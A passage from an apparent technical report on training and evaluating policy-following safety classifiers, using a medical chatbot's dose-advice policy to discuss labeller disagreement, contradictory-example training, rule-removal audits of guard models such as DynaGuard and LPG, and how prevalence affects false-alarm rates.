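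That reply is convincing for a word like "general", where the operator hadn't made a decision, but less so when experts disagree about what good advice is. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists could not reliably agree on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate, and attributes this to their different professional frameworks. An operator could get consistent labels by writing a policy that follows one framework, but many psychiatrists would still consider some of those labels wrong.

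Lawmakers face the same problem, and they sometimes leave rules broad on purpose. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons: vague wording is easier to agree on, and it leaves room for unforeseen cases. The paper proposes either rewriting the rule or keeping it and adding instructions for interpreting it. For the medical policy, such an instruction might be: "If an answer could be read either way, ask whether the user would take it as advice about their own case." On 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, both remedies significantly improved consistency across a panel of interpreters. The interpreters could still agree on the wrong verdict, so someone has to check that the instruction leads to the labels the operator wants.

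### Labels made under another policy

An operator who borrows public data also borrows the policy behind its labels. *CourtGuard* gives an example from a public dataset called JailJudge. A user asks how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs, and the chatbot explains how to mix them and says that the treatment can help regulate blood sugar. The correct label depends on the policy:

| Policy | Label |
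|---|---|
| Forbids only help with crime or violence | Compliant |
| Forbids false information presented as fact | Violating |
| The medical policy, if the user asks out of curiosity | Compliant |
| The medical policy, if the user mentions their own diabetes | Violating |

JailJudge labels the answer safe, and *CourtGuard* treats that label as a mistake because the answer breaks a rule against misinformation. The label may be a mistake, but it could also be correct under the original labellers' instructions. The example also exposes a gap in the medical policy, which allows dangerous misinformation if the chatbot doesn't direct it at a particular person. The operator should add a rule about accuracy and then relabel. Changing only this label would make the training data contradict the written policy.

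It is often impossible to find out which policy produced a label. According to Chakrabarti and colleagues, most public benchmarks don't disclose the instructions their labellers received, and some instructions are as thin as "label hate speech".

Labels carried over from another dataset can be wrong even after the categories are matched. To build GuardZoo, Mo and colleagues had to align the categories of its source datasets, for example by merging one dataset's "violence and physical harm" with another's category for violence and for aiding and abetting it. They relabelled everything because carrying over the old labels "introduces mismatch and noise".

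Labelling the data with an existing guard model also imports that model's policy. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compares LlamaGuard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard on the same responses. They flagged similar shares, 14%, 17% and 20% respectively, but the kappa between pairs of models was only 0.47 to 0.66 because each was more sensitive to different kinds of harm.

A label can also be wrong because it was based on a fuller version of the policy than the model receives. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) found a tax question whose label depends on tax rates that are in the full law but missing from the excerpt given to the model. An operator makes the same mistake by labelling answers under a ten-page policy and then training the classifier on a one-page summary.

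Xiao and Cai also searched for identical inputs with opposite labels in PolicyGuardBench, the dataset that pairs agents' logs with invented policies. They found 279 groups of them, containing 780 records. In one version of the test set, any classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input must disagree with at least 61 of the 11,545 labels. That is only 0.5%, but the search finds only exact duplicates. The labels may conflict because some are wrong, or because the summarised logs lost the detail that decided the label. Xiao and Cai don't propose corrections, because showing that an input doesn't support its label doesn't prove the opposite label right. Operators can run the same search on their own data in minutes.

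### How well do human labellers agree?

How much labellers agree depends heavily on the question. In the main test set of *WildGuard*, they agreed more on whether a response was a refusal than on whether it was harmful. Carelessness should have affected both questions, so much of the gap is probably because "harmful" is harder to define. Some of it may also reflect how common each answer is, which affects kappa, the measure of agreement.

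Better instructions can raise agreement among labellers, even without better labellers. *HarmPot* (2024) describes a project that rated how much offline harm a social media post could cause. Agreement was low in the first round, but it doubled after the researchers merged overlapping categories, added some new ones and clarified the guidelines. It was still modest, and they decided to publish each person's labels separately rather than try to raise it further.

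The table also includes *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), in which three experts rated text as safe, potentially harmful or harmful. The agreement scores are kappas, or similar measures used when there are more than two labellers.

| Dataset | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *WildGuard* | Is the response a refusal? | 0.72 |
| *WildGuard* | Is the prompt harmful? | 0.55 |
| *WildGuard* | Is the response harmful? | 0.50 |
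| *HarmPot*, first guidelines | How much harm could the post cause? | 0.25 |
| *HarmPot*, revised guidelines | How much harm could the post cause? | 0.53 |
| *GuardTrace-VL* | Safe, potentially harmful or harmful? | 0.74 |

The last figure isn't comparable with the others. It apparently measures agreement after discussion, since the experts had discussed ambiguous cases until they reached a consensus, and the figure covers texts on which their first votes had all differed. To test a policy, an operator needs the labels people gave before any discussion.

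Complete definitions don't guarantee agreement. *ATBench* (2026) gave three graduate students the full definitions and rules for classifying 50 unsafe agent logs. They matched about 85% of the final labels for where the risk came from and what harm resulted, but two of them matched only 70% and 60% of the labels for how the agent had failed. Agreement can be high on narrower tasks. Google's advertising experts, for example, had a kappa of about 0.8.

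### What to do with disputed examples

Most disputes should disappear once someone has corrected the slips, revised the policy and relabelled the affected texts. Suppose the leaflet answer is still in dispute after that, with three of five labellers calling it violating. An operator can treat it in four ways:

| Treatment | What the classifier learns from the answer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
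| Drop it | Nothing | Its score on similar answers is left to chance |
| Use the majority label | The answer is violating | A 3–2 vote counts as much as a 5–0 vote |
| Put it in a third class | The answer is disputed | Someone must decide what happens to disputed answers |
| Keep the spread of votes | The answer is violating with probability 0.6 | Every disputed text needs several votes |

Dropping disputed texts from training data is reasonable if there are few of them, but dropping them from a test set makes the test easier. *WildGuard* includes a second test set that keeps only the responses on which labellers agreed. Alibaba's Qwen team later tested the WildGuard classifier and measured an F1 of 94.7% on responses from the second set and 75.4% on the main test set. The two sets differ in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the filtering.

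Majority voting can hide consistent minority views. Oesterling and colleagues found that most of the demographic groups they studied considered certain responses unsafe that the overall majority had passed. An operator applying its own policy has another reason not to rely on a vote, because the labellers' job is to apply the policy. A 3–2 split should therefore go to the person responsible for the policy's wording, who can write the decision into the text.

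Qwen (2025) used a third class in Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Its "controversial" label covers content whose harmfulness depends on context or on which applications might have different standards. To assign this label without human votes, Qwen split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with a larger share of safe examples and one with a larger share of unsafe ones, so that one was stricter than the other. Each pair then labelled the half it wasn't trained on, and texts on which the two models disagreed were labelled controversial.

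The label therefore marks texts whose verdict changes with the balance of the training data, and these may not be the texts that people disagree about. If every leaflet answer in the training data were labelled as violating, both models would probably flag such answers, even if people were evenly divided about them.

An operator can count controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The table gives F1 for the 4-billion-parameter model with and without this third class. The last column is the average F1 across the seven sets of responses that Qwen tested.

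| Version | ToxicChat prompts | OpenAI moderation prompts | Aegis prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 71.1 | 70.2 | 86.1 | 82.2 |
| Three classes, strict | 66.2 | 67.9 | 90.9 | 83.1 |
| Three classes, loose | 80.9 | 80.2 | 75.3 | 81.1 |

For prompts, the right mode improves F1 by 5 to 10 points on these three datasets, because their policies differ in strictness. The wrong mode lowers F1 by a similar amount on Aegis. For responses, strict mode gains only about one point, most of it from a single set that includes models' reasoning. Qwen reports that policies conflict less over responses than over prompts, so a third class may be less useful to an operator who judges only responses. The comparison also lacks a two-class model with an adjusted threshold, which might have achieved much of the gain. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a competing system, criticises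 the two modes as too rigid because an operator can't be strict about self-harm and lenient about politics, or choose a setting in between.

Keeping the spread of votes allows finer adjustment. If q is the share of labellers who called a text violating and p is the classifier's probability, the usual loss becomes

L = −q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = q. For the leaflet answer, training pushes the score towards 0.6 instead of 1. The operator can then set the threshold above or below 0.6, or send answers with middling scores to a reviewer.

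*PluriHarms* (2026) argues for preserving disagreement between labellers because it can be informative about them and the text. Oesterling and colleagues cite studies in which modelling labellers individually improved later results. But WildGuard and Qwen3Guard learn from one label per text, so their scores don't show whether training on vote shares would produce a better policy classifier.

A few votes also give only a rough estimate. If labellers in general were evenly divided on an answer, a panel of five would still vote 4–1 or 5–0 in 37.5% of cases. And a share of 0.6 doesn't show why people disagreed. Two of the five labellers may have misread the answer, or the policy may support both readings, but the classifier would learn the same score either way.

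## Does the classifier apply the written policy or a general sense of harm?

A classifier trained with a clear policy and correct labels can still learn to ignore the policy if the answer alone is enough to predict every label in the training data.

Suppose the operator of the medical chatbot takes 10,000 public safety examples, puts a suitable policy in front of each one and trains a classifier on the result. Bomb-making instructions always appear under a policy that forbids them, and soup recipes always appear under a policy that allows them. In this data,

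P(violating | answer, policy) = P(violating | answer),

so reading the policy doesn't improve the model's predictions, and training never penalises it for skipping the text. The classifier will look accurate on test examples built in the same way. It will fail on a policy that departs from common ideas of harm, such as a ban on polite and medically correct doses. A few conflicting examples don't help much. If the policy overrides the common view in 3% of the training data, a model that ignores it loses at most 3 points of accuracy.

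Hoover and colleagues saw something similar when they trained Qwen3-4B on four ordinary safety datasets, which they had rewritten to include simple policies such as a ban on harmful content. The model did well on WildGuard's conventional safety examples, but its F1 on DynaBench's business rules rose only from 26.7% to 33.3%. Training the same way on DynaBench's training policies raised it to 75.4%. Some of that gain must come from training data that resembled the test. Still, every example in the safety-only training included a policy, and the model barely learned to apply new ones.

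### Removing the broken rule

A simple test is to take an answer that the classifier flags, delete the rule that the answer breaks, and run the classifier again. The correct verdict is now "compliant", unless the answer breaks another rule. For example, "I'd have two with breakfast and two with dinner" breaks the dose rule. If the classifier still flags it under a policy that only forbids diagnoses, the verdict didn't depend on the dose rule.

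*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) ran this test on DynaBench cases with three models: Qwen3-4B answering directly, the same model with written reasoning, and DynaGuard-8B, the specialised classifier that Hoover and colleagues trained on DynaBench. A separate test changed the order of the rules in GuardSet-X, a benchmark in which a single rule decides each label, so reordering should never change a verdict.

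| Model | Correct change after removal | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, reordered | Same verdict across orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 75.60% | 72.83% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 82% | 77.25% | 77.68% | 89.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 81.65% | 74.23% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard's verdicts do depend on whether it has a policy at all. When Li and colleagues deleted every rule, all three models labelled nearly everything safe, and their F1 scores fell below 6%. But when only the broken rule was missing, DynaGuard usually still reported a violation, which was wrong because the conversation broke none of the remaining rules. Those rules seem to have been enough to trigger a check for violations, but DynaGuard based its verdict on something else.

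The removal figures are hard to compare across models because it is unclear from the paper whether they cover every violating case or only those a model had flagged under the full policy. This matters a lot for Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy of 63% and F1 of 27% on DynaBench imply that it correctly flagged violations in only about 7% of all test cases. If its 64% removal figure includes violations it missed under the full policy, much of that figure comes from rarely flagging anything, and a classifier that never flags anything would score 100%. An operator who runs this test should count only the cases the classifier flagged at first. The operator should also delete an irrelevant rule from each policy as a check, since that shouldn't change the verdict.

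Scoring examples in pairs avoids the same problem. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which covers image classifiers, tests the same image under two policies that require opposite verdicts, and counts the pair only if the model gets both right. A classifier that ignores the policy therefore scores zero, as does one that ignores what decides the label on Gardner and colleagues' consistency measure.

### Did fine-tuning make the classifier worse at reading policies?

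Li and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that fine-tuning on policies "eroded" an ability that general models keep. They compared DynaGuard-8B, an 8-billion-parameter classifier, with a 4-billion-parameter general model, but didn't test Qwen3-8B, the model from which Hoover and colleagues built DynaGuard-8B. To show erosion, they would have needed to run the removal test on Qwen3-8B before and after the fine-tuning.

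However, the existing same-size comparisons mostly favour DynaGuard over Qwen3. In Hoover and colleagues' tests, F1 on DynaBench was 60.7% for Qwen3-8B and 73.1% for DynaGuard-8B. Li and colleagues made DynaBench harder by reordering the rules in half of the cases and removing the broken rules from 30% of the violating ones. On this version, DynaGuard-4B's F1 was 53.2%, twice that of Qwen3-4B, although its accuracy was lower, at 59.5% against 63.1%. A higher F1 doesn't rule out erosion, since a classifier could get better at finding violations while relying less on the exact rule. But the claim needs stronger evidence than a comparison between models of different sizes.

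The reordering result is also less damaging than DynaGuard-8B's 7.4-point loss suggests. The model was still more accurate than Qwen3-4B after reordering, and its verdicts were more consistent across orders. Another specialised classifier, GuardReasoner-3B, gained 6.4 points when the order changed. There is no obvious reason a new order should help, so something peculiar to the original order may have affected the models differently.

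Li and colleagues have a stake in the comparison because they propose a competing classifier, the Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG). It has 4 billion parameters and runs ten internal steps before giving a verdict, without writing them out as text. On the harder DynaBench, LPG and DynaGuard-8B were nearly tied, at 72.2% and 71.8% accuracy. LPG scored 15 points higher on GuardSet-X, but its training data included 7,491 GuardSet-X examples. Li and colleagues didn't run the separate removal test on LPG.

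### An outside audit of LPG

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues later ran that test on LPG in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026). Their cases come in sets of four, pairing each of two rules with each of two situations. In one set, a bank may use simplified checks on a dormant account only if the balance is below a limit. The account holds $2,500.

| Rule | Retail account | Institutional account |
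|---|---|---|
| Limits of $1,000 for retail and $5,000 for institutional accounts | Violating | Compliant |
| Limits of $5,000 for retail and $1,000 for institutional accounts | Compliant | Violating |

Each rule and each situation appears once with each label, so neither predicts the label by itself. Other benchmarks lack this safeguard. On SafePyramid, Sadhu and colleagues found that a simple word-counting model could predict the labels well from the rule alone.

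LPG flagged 182 of 200 violating cases. Removing the broken rule changed the verdict to "safe" in 44.5% of those 182, and removing the entire policy had the same effect. Replacing the broken rule with one that permits the same behaviour changed the verdict in only 7.1%. LPG identified the position of the broken rule correctly in 91 to 95% of cases, so it could find the relevant rule but often didn't use the rule's content.

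The 7.1% probably overstates the failure. A classifier has to find the right limit and compare it with $2,500 to notice that the new rule permits the behaviour, so some errors may come from weak arithmetic. The 44.5% is better evidence, because no arithmetic is needed when the rule is gone. It can't be compared directly with DynaGuard's 36%, which comes from different cases.

LPG judged all four cases correctly in 1% of the sets, while random guessing would get 6.25%. An 8-billion-parameter general model got no complete set right when it had to answer immediately, but about three quarters of a sample of 40 sets right when it could reason step by step first. A model of this size can therefore do the task, but the classifiers that answer quickly, which most operators want, did badly on it. Sadhu and colleagues report that the detector they were promoting also failed these tests.

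### Opposite labels for the same text

Chakrabarti and colleagues tried to prevent this failure through the training data. They used what they call contradictory example training, in which the same text appears under strict and permissive policies with opposite correct labels, so a model that ignores the policy must get some examples wrong. The table shows an example with three policies on medical advice.

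| Answer | Strict: no mention of any dose | Medical policy: no personal dose | Permissive: standard packet doses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A pharmacist can help you choose." | Compliant | Compliant | Compliant |
| "The 400 mg on the box is the amount in each tablet." | Violating | Compliant | Compliant |
| "Take 400 mg three times a day." | Violating | Violating | Compliant |
| "Take double the dose on the packet." | Violating | Violating | Violating |

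If a text violates a share q of the policies it is paired with, a classifier that ignores the policy can label it correctly at most max(q, 1 − q) of the time. This limit is two thirds for the two middle rows and 10 out of 12, or 83%, for the whole table. Because 83% is still a respectable score, the training set has to include many texts whose correct label changes with the policy. If it used only the two middle answers under the strict and permissive policies, the limit would fall to 50%.

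Another weakness of the table is that a classifier could get all 12 cells right without working out what any rule covers. It could rank the answers by how risky they sound and the policies by how strict they sound, then flag an answer when the two ranks together are high enough.

CoPE's training data partly addresses this gap. For each of seven subjects, including hate speech and self-harm, the team wrote a moderate policy and four variants ranging from very permissive to very strict. They used binocular labelling to make the policies clear and worded each variant differently. For some subjects, they also made three to five versions of each policy by deleting a definition or a protected group and leaving the rest unchanged. Two such versions can look equally strict but require opposite labels for an insult aimed at a group that only one of them protects. This turned one original policy into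 roughly 15 to 25, and the team relabelled the same texts under each.

An operator could go further and use the audit's four-way design for its training data. One policy would forbid doses for children and allow them for adults, and the other would do the reverse. The operator would pair each policy with an answer about a child and a matching answer about an adult, so neither the policy nor the answer alone would predict the label. It is unclear how well a small classifier would learn from such sets. Sadhu and colleagues trained small probes on theirs, and the best probe got all four labels right in 11% of the sets. But a probe only reads a model's internal activations and can't change how the model processes the rule.

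### How well does CoPE follow a policy?

Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE on texts and policy variants held out from training. The table compares some of its F1 scores with those of GPT-4o and two classifiers with fixed categories, LlamaGuard3 and ShieldGemma.

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | LlamaGuard3-8B | ShieldGemma-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, internal data | 91% | 87% | 74% | 80% |
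| Hate speech, Ethos (outside benchmark) | 84% | 84% | 83% | 82% |
| Sexual content, internal data | 89% | 82% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-harm, internal data | 88% | 88% | 73% | 78% |
| Harassment, internal data | 73% | 30% | not reported | 52% |

Most of the test labels, like the training labels, came from binocular labelling. CoPE had therefore been trained on the labelling tool's patterns, including any mistakes that the human review missed, while the other models had not. This probably explains part of CoPE's lead.

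Ethos avoids that problem but is a weak test of whether a model applies the written policy. The two fixed-category classifiers came within two points of CoPE, so a general sense of what counts as hate speech is nearly enough to do well on Ethos. The internal hate speech data separates the models more clearly, as expected if its labels depend on the policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues can't tell whether the weak harassment result comes from inconsistent data or from the difficulty of the subject.

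The experiments also don't include a version of CoPE trained without contradictory examples, so they don't show how much the method contributed. The results omit the share of texts that CoPE labelled correctly under both a strict and a permissive policy, which would be the most direct evidence of whether it applies the written policy.

### CoPE-B

Zentropi, the company behind CoPE, released a successor, *CoPE-B-A4B*, in May 2026. According to its model card, it builds on a Google model that has 25.2 billion parameters and uses 3.8 billion at a time, and its training again relies on contradictory examples. The card also compares it with the base model before fine-tuning, a comparison missing from the first paper.

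| Model | Average F1 over seven subjects | Harassment | Sexual content | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE-B | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CoPE (first version) | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| CoPE-B's base model, no fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

Fine-tuning raised the average by 5 points but lowered the scores for sexual content and drugs. The biggest gain was on toxic speech, from 0.65 to 0.80, where Zentropi tests an unusual policy. That fits the idea that training helps most when a policy departs from common usage, although it could also mean that the model learned Zentropi's definition. The test policies were new to the model, but the labels again came from Zentropi's own process, this time with four passes by language models.

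Small differences in these averages don't mean much, since changing the test set can change a score by more than that. For example, the first CoPE scored 91% on hate speech in the original paper and 81% here.

Zentropi says the main improvement in CoPE-B is that policies steer it better, but the model card includes no direct measurement of this, and the company promised a separate benchmark for it. ROOST, an organisation that promotes open safety tools, welcomed the release and noted that practitioners lack reliable benchmarks for safety models, and that classifiers that read a user's own policy are even harder to compare.

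### Changing the policy list and naming the rule

Contradictory policies take a lot of work to write. It is easier to change the list of rules in every training example. Li and colleagues gave each text a new list of up to ten rules in random order, and in 30% of cases they added one or two rules from another dataset. Then a model can't rely on a rule's position or memorise a fixed list.

In their published recipe, though, the list for each violating text always included the rule it broke. The recipe doesn't mention harmful texts labelled "compliant" because the list omits the rule they would break. Without such examples, a model can still judge by the text alone, which may explain why LPG so often kept flagging cases after the rule was removed.

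*SingGuard* trains a classifier for text and images on full lists of rules, partial lists, single rules and reworded rules. It also adds exemptions to rules or widens their scope. The label is recalculated after every policy change, so the same text can change from violating to compliant or the other way round. On a test with changing rules, the classifier's accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 64.7% for an untuned model of the same size. The training also included written reasoning and reinforcement learning, so the gain can't be attributed to the policy changes alone.

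Another remedy is to make the classifier name the rule that the text breaks. The number of the rule depends on the list, so the model has to look at the list to get it right. Here is how both remedies could apply to the breakfast-and-dinner answer:

| Rules in the training example | Correct output |
|---|---|
| 1. No diagnoses. 2. No doses. 3. No insults. | Violating, rule 2 |
| 1. No doses. 2. No insults. | Violating, rule 1 |
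| 1. No diagnoses. 2. No insults. | Compliant |
| 1. No diagnoses. 2. No doses for children. | Compliant, if the user is an adult |

The last two rows are essential because, with only the first two, a model could match the answer's topic to a rule's topic without checking what the rule forbids, as LPG apparently did. *AdaGuard* (2026), which also requires the classifier to list every broken rule, gives an example of how fine the distinction can be. An AI agent that tries to run a forbidden operation and fails has broken a rule against attempting the operation but not a rule against completing it.

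Li and colleagues come closest to testing these remedies. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on LPG's data to give its verdict without the internal steps. It scored 68.1% on the harder DynaBench, compared with 59.5% for DynaGuard-4B. The two training sets differed in many ways, so it isn't clear whether the varied lists, the named rules or the different mix of examples explains the higher score.

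Some developers also train on written reasoning about each rule. *Scaling Policy Compliance Assessment in Language Models with Policy Reasoning Traces* (Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) found that, for privacy laws, this improved both the verdicts and the citation of clauses. But the model that writes the reasoning may judge harm by criteria that aren't in the policy, so *AdaGuard* (2026), a different project from the AdaGuard above, uses a second model to check for this.

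### What to relabel when the policy changes

If the operator of the medical chatbot decides to allow standard doses of over-the-counter painkillers, the amount of relabelling needed depends on the classifier's design.

| Design | Training labels to check | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed policy, one verdict | Every example that the change could affect | Always |
| Fixed categories, one score each | Examples in the affected category | Always |
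| Policy as input | None, if each example keeps its original policy text | Only if the classifier doesn't follow the new text |
| Library of past cases | Stored cases that the change could affect | None |

When a classifier is trained on a single policy and that policy changes to allow something new, only the violating examples need another look, because the change can't make a compliant example violating. Suppose the training set has 5,000 violating examples and the change relaxes the dose rule. If the records show that 1,500 of them broke only that rule, a reviewer can read those 1,500 and skip the rest. "That is a tension headache, so take 400 mg" still violates the policy because it also gives a diagnosis. This is another reason to record which rules each example breaks.

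A new ban has the opposite effect, and can change only the labels of compliant examples. These often include thousands of logged answers that the operator labelled compliant without reading them, because violations were rare. If the operator bans quoting leaflets, and 5% of ordinary answers quote one, labelling answers this way would add 50 wrong labels for every 1,000 logged answers.

Relabelling old examples may not be enough, because the new policy changes the boundary between compliant and non-compliant answers. Once standard doses are allowed, the classifier has to distinguish the maximum dose on the packet from a slightly higher one. The old training set may contain few answers close to that boundary, so the operator should collect or generate some.

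When the policy is part of the input, the old examples remain correct because each label applies to the policy text stored with it. Changing the labels without changing that text would create errors. The operator still needs new test labels. It could choose 100 answers whose correct label has changed and 100 whose label has not, then run the classifier on them under the new policy. If the classifier still flags most of the answers that give standard doses, editing the policy text hasn't worked. The operator can then add those answers to the training data twice, once under each policy, with opposite labels.

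The fourth design avoids retraining by comparing each text with labelled precedents. *CaseLaw*, the system in *Case as Judge* (2026), retrieves similar past cases and classifies the text by a vote over their labels. After a policy change, the operator edits the library of cases. *Case as Judge* tests the system on 50,000 social media posts, including 10,000 whose labels changed with the policy. If a fixed-policy classifier were trained on similar posts, a change of that size would make one in five of its training labels wrong until someone corrected them.

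## How can you tell whether the finished classifier works?

Developers commonly hold back part of their labelled examples during training and test the finished classifier on them. This shows whether the classifier has just memorised its training texts. It is poor at revealing mistakes in the data, because the held-out examples came from the same generator and labeller as the training examples and contain the same mistakes.

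Suppose a test set for the medical policy has 500 violating and 500 compliant examples, but 50 of those labelled "violating" are softened answers that actually comply. A classifier that learned this mistake in training flags all 50 and can score 100%. A classifier that applies the policy correctly passes them and scores at most 95%, so an operator choosing based on these scores would pick the worse classifier.

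### Synthetic and human test scores

*BARRED*, which trained its classifiers on debated synthetic examples, reports two test scores for each of its four tasks. The synthetic test sets were generated much like the training data, but they were better than an ordinary held-out set because they used different starting texts and settings and a person verified every label. Each cell below gives accuracy in percent, with the synthetic score first.

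| Task | 14-billion-parameter model, trained | Same model, untrained | GPT-4.1, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated messages | 91 / 93 | 54 / 48 | 90 / 90 |
| Employee privacy | 97 / 85 | 59 / 53 | 97 / 82 |
| Plan checking | 98 / 92 | 40 / 50 | 58 / 80 |
| Health advice | 98 / 85 | 72 / 60 | 97 / 85 |

On health advice, the trained model scored 13 points lower on human-labelled examples than on synthetic ones. The synthetic training data can't be the main cause, because the untrained model and GPT-4.1 never saw it and each scored 12 points lower too. The two test sets must differ in difficulty or in what they count as advice. The human-labelled texts came from an outside benchmark, whose labellers may have defined advice differently.

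The plan-checking results are more concerning. GPT-4.1 scored much lower on the synthetic plans than on the human-curated ones, while the trained model scored higher. The trained model led GPT-4.1 by 40 points on the synthetic plans but by only 12 on the human-curated ones, so the synthetic scores alone would overstate its advantage. Training evidently taught the model something about this generator's plans that helped less on other plans.

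The two-point difference on repeated messages is within chance for sets of 114 and 158 examples. Applying that rule is mainly a matter of counting how often a user repeats a message, so there is little room for the generator's labels to differ from a human's. The two sets may also resemble each other because the developers added 124 of the 158 human examples themselves. That can't be the whole explanation, since they added most of the privacy examples too, and the gap there was 12 points.

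An operator with two such test sets should run an untrained model on both. If the untrained model shows the same gap in performance as the trained classifier, the gap comes from a difference between the sets. If only the trained classifier does worse on the human set, it has probably learned patterns specific to the generator, perhaps including the source shortcut.

Human-curated data can have its own defects. In the collection that *BARRED* adapted for plan checking, all 112 faulty plans had the same fault, a missing closing tag, so a classifier that looked only for the tag would have caught every one. *BARRED* restored the tags, used 30 of the plans as seeds for training data, and kept the other 82 as compliant test cases. A person then introduced a variety of faults to make 82 violating test cases.

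### What a test set should contain

For the medical chatbot, it would be better to build a test set with four parts and report a score for each, because a single undivided set can't measure everything about a classifier's performance.

| Part | Where it comes from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | Recent logs, chosen without regard to any classifier's score | False positive rate, and the share of flags that are right |
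| Real violations | Searches, complaints, audits and a sample of low-scoring answers | Recall on each rule |
| Near-misses | Real compliant answers that mention medicines or symptoms | False alarms close to the boundary |
| Synthetic violations | A generator that played no part in the training | A rough check on rules that have no real violations yet |

The people who label the test set should work from the policy text without seeing the classifier's verdicts, and they should not have labelled the training data. If a language model labelled the training data, the same model shouldn't label the test set, because the classifier would be marked correct for repeating that model's errors, a problem that CoPE's scores had.

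Near-misses need their own score because they are rare in traffic and common among false alarms. Suppose they make up 2% of the chatbot's compliant answers, and the classifier wrongly flags 30% of them but only 0.4% of the rest. The overall false positive rate is

0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.4% ≈ 1.0%.

Three in five false alarms come from that 2% of answers, and nearly a third of users who ask what "400 mg" on a packet means get one, even though the overall false positive rate sounds respectable. A test made up only of violations and near-misses would overstate the overall rate, putting it at 30%.

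The random sample has to be large, but a reviewer needs to read only the answers the classifier flags. Suppose it flags 110 of 10,000 random answers, and the reviewer finds that 100 of those comply with the policy. The false positive rate is then very close to 1%, because nearly all of the 10,000 answers comply. With sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 1.2%. If the sample had 1,000 answers and 10 false positives, the range would be 0.5% to 1.8%.

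Recall is harder to measure, since someone has to find violations that the classifier might miss. If it catches 45 of 50 violations in a test set, its measured recall is 90%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 78% to 97%. If the operator found all 50 with an earlier version of the same classifier, even that range is too optimistic, because the test set leaves out violations that both versions miss.

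*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) shows that a classifier can score perfectly on obvious cases and still raise mostly false flags. The paper studies the monitoring of MagicSchool, a set of AI tools for schools, where 21 prompted language models each check for one kind of failure, such as a factual error or excessive praise. On 2,482 synthetic test conversations, the models raised 4,002 flags, of which only 24 (0.6%) were correct. The team then reworded the instructions, changed some of the models and, for most kinds of failure, required several runs to agree before raising a flag. This cut the flags to 88, of which 43 were correct.

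The team wrote 570 blatant failures, between 12 and 79 of each kind, to check that the stricter setup still caught serious ones. It caught them all, but the median score had also been 100% before the changes, so this test was unlikely to reveal a loss. Requiring several runs to agree mostly removes flags on cases where the model is uncertain, and nobody measured recall on moderate or borderline failures. An equivalent test for the medical policy would include "Take 400 mg of ibuprofen three times a day" but leave out "Since yesterday's amount helped, I'd stick with it".

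Rohlfs and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the final settings using the same 2,482 conversations on which they report the results, so the figures probably overstate how well the new setup works. An operator who tries ten thresholds on the test set and reports the best one makes the same mistake. The operator should choose the threshold using separate validation examples and leave the test set unused until the end.

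### How many flags will be right?

Suppose a classifier has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 1%, and 0.1% of the chatbot's answers break the policy. Of 100,000 answers, 100 are violations, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 compliant answers, which is 999. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged answers, about 8%, actually break the policy.

The table applies the same classifier to streams with different shares of violations.

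| Prevalence | Violations flagged per 100,000 answers | False alarms per 100,000 answers | Share of flags that are right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 99% | 94% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% | 62% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% | 15% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 2% |

Papers often report results on test sets where about half the examples are violations, as in the first row. The classifier is equally good in every row, so an F1 of 94% on a balanced test is a poor guide to how it will perform in use. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.09% for half of the flags to be right.

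Whether 8% is acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged answer. A reviewer checking stored conversations would read 1,089 flagged answers instead of all 100,000. If the classifier blocks every answer it flags, it blocks 999 acceptable answers to stop 90 bad ones. In that case, the operator would want a higher threshold or a second, more accurate model to check the flags.

### Estimating how often the chatbot breaks the policy

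Operators also use classifiers to measure the violation rate, for example to check whether a new version of the chatbot behaves better. The share of answers flagged is a poor estimate of that rate. In the example above, it is 1.089%, almost eleven times the true rate of 0.1%.

In principle, the operator can correct for this. Let θ be the true violation rate, r the classifier's recall and f its false positive rate. The flag rate F then has the same form as the share of texts that Pinterest's labellers mark as violating:

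F = rθ + f(1 − θ) = f + (r − f)θ.

Solving for θ gives

θ = (F − f) / (r − f).

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives the formula and notes that it cannot be used when r equals f, because the test is then as likely to be positive for a healthy person as for a sick one. With the figures above, the correction recovers the true rate, as (1.089% − 1%) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.1%.

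It works only because the assumed false positive rate was exactly right. Suppose the operator measured 1% in summer, and in winter more users ask about cold remedies. If near-misses rise from 2% to 3.7% of compliant answers, the false positive rate rises to about 1.5%, although neither the classifier nor the chatbot has changed. The flag rate becomes 0.09% + 0.999 × 1.5% ≈ 1.59%. An operator who still assumes 1% gets

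(1.59% − 1%) / 0.89 ≈ 0.66%,

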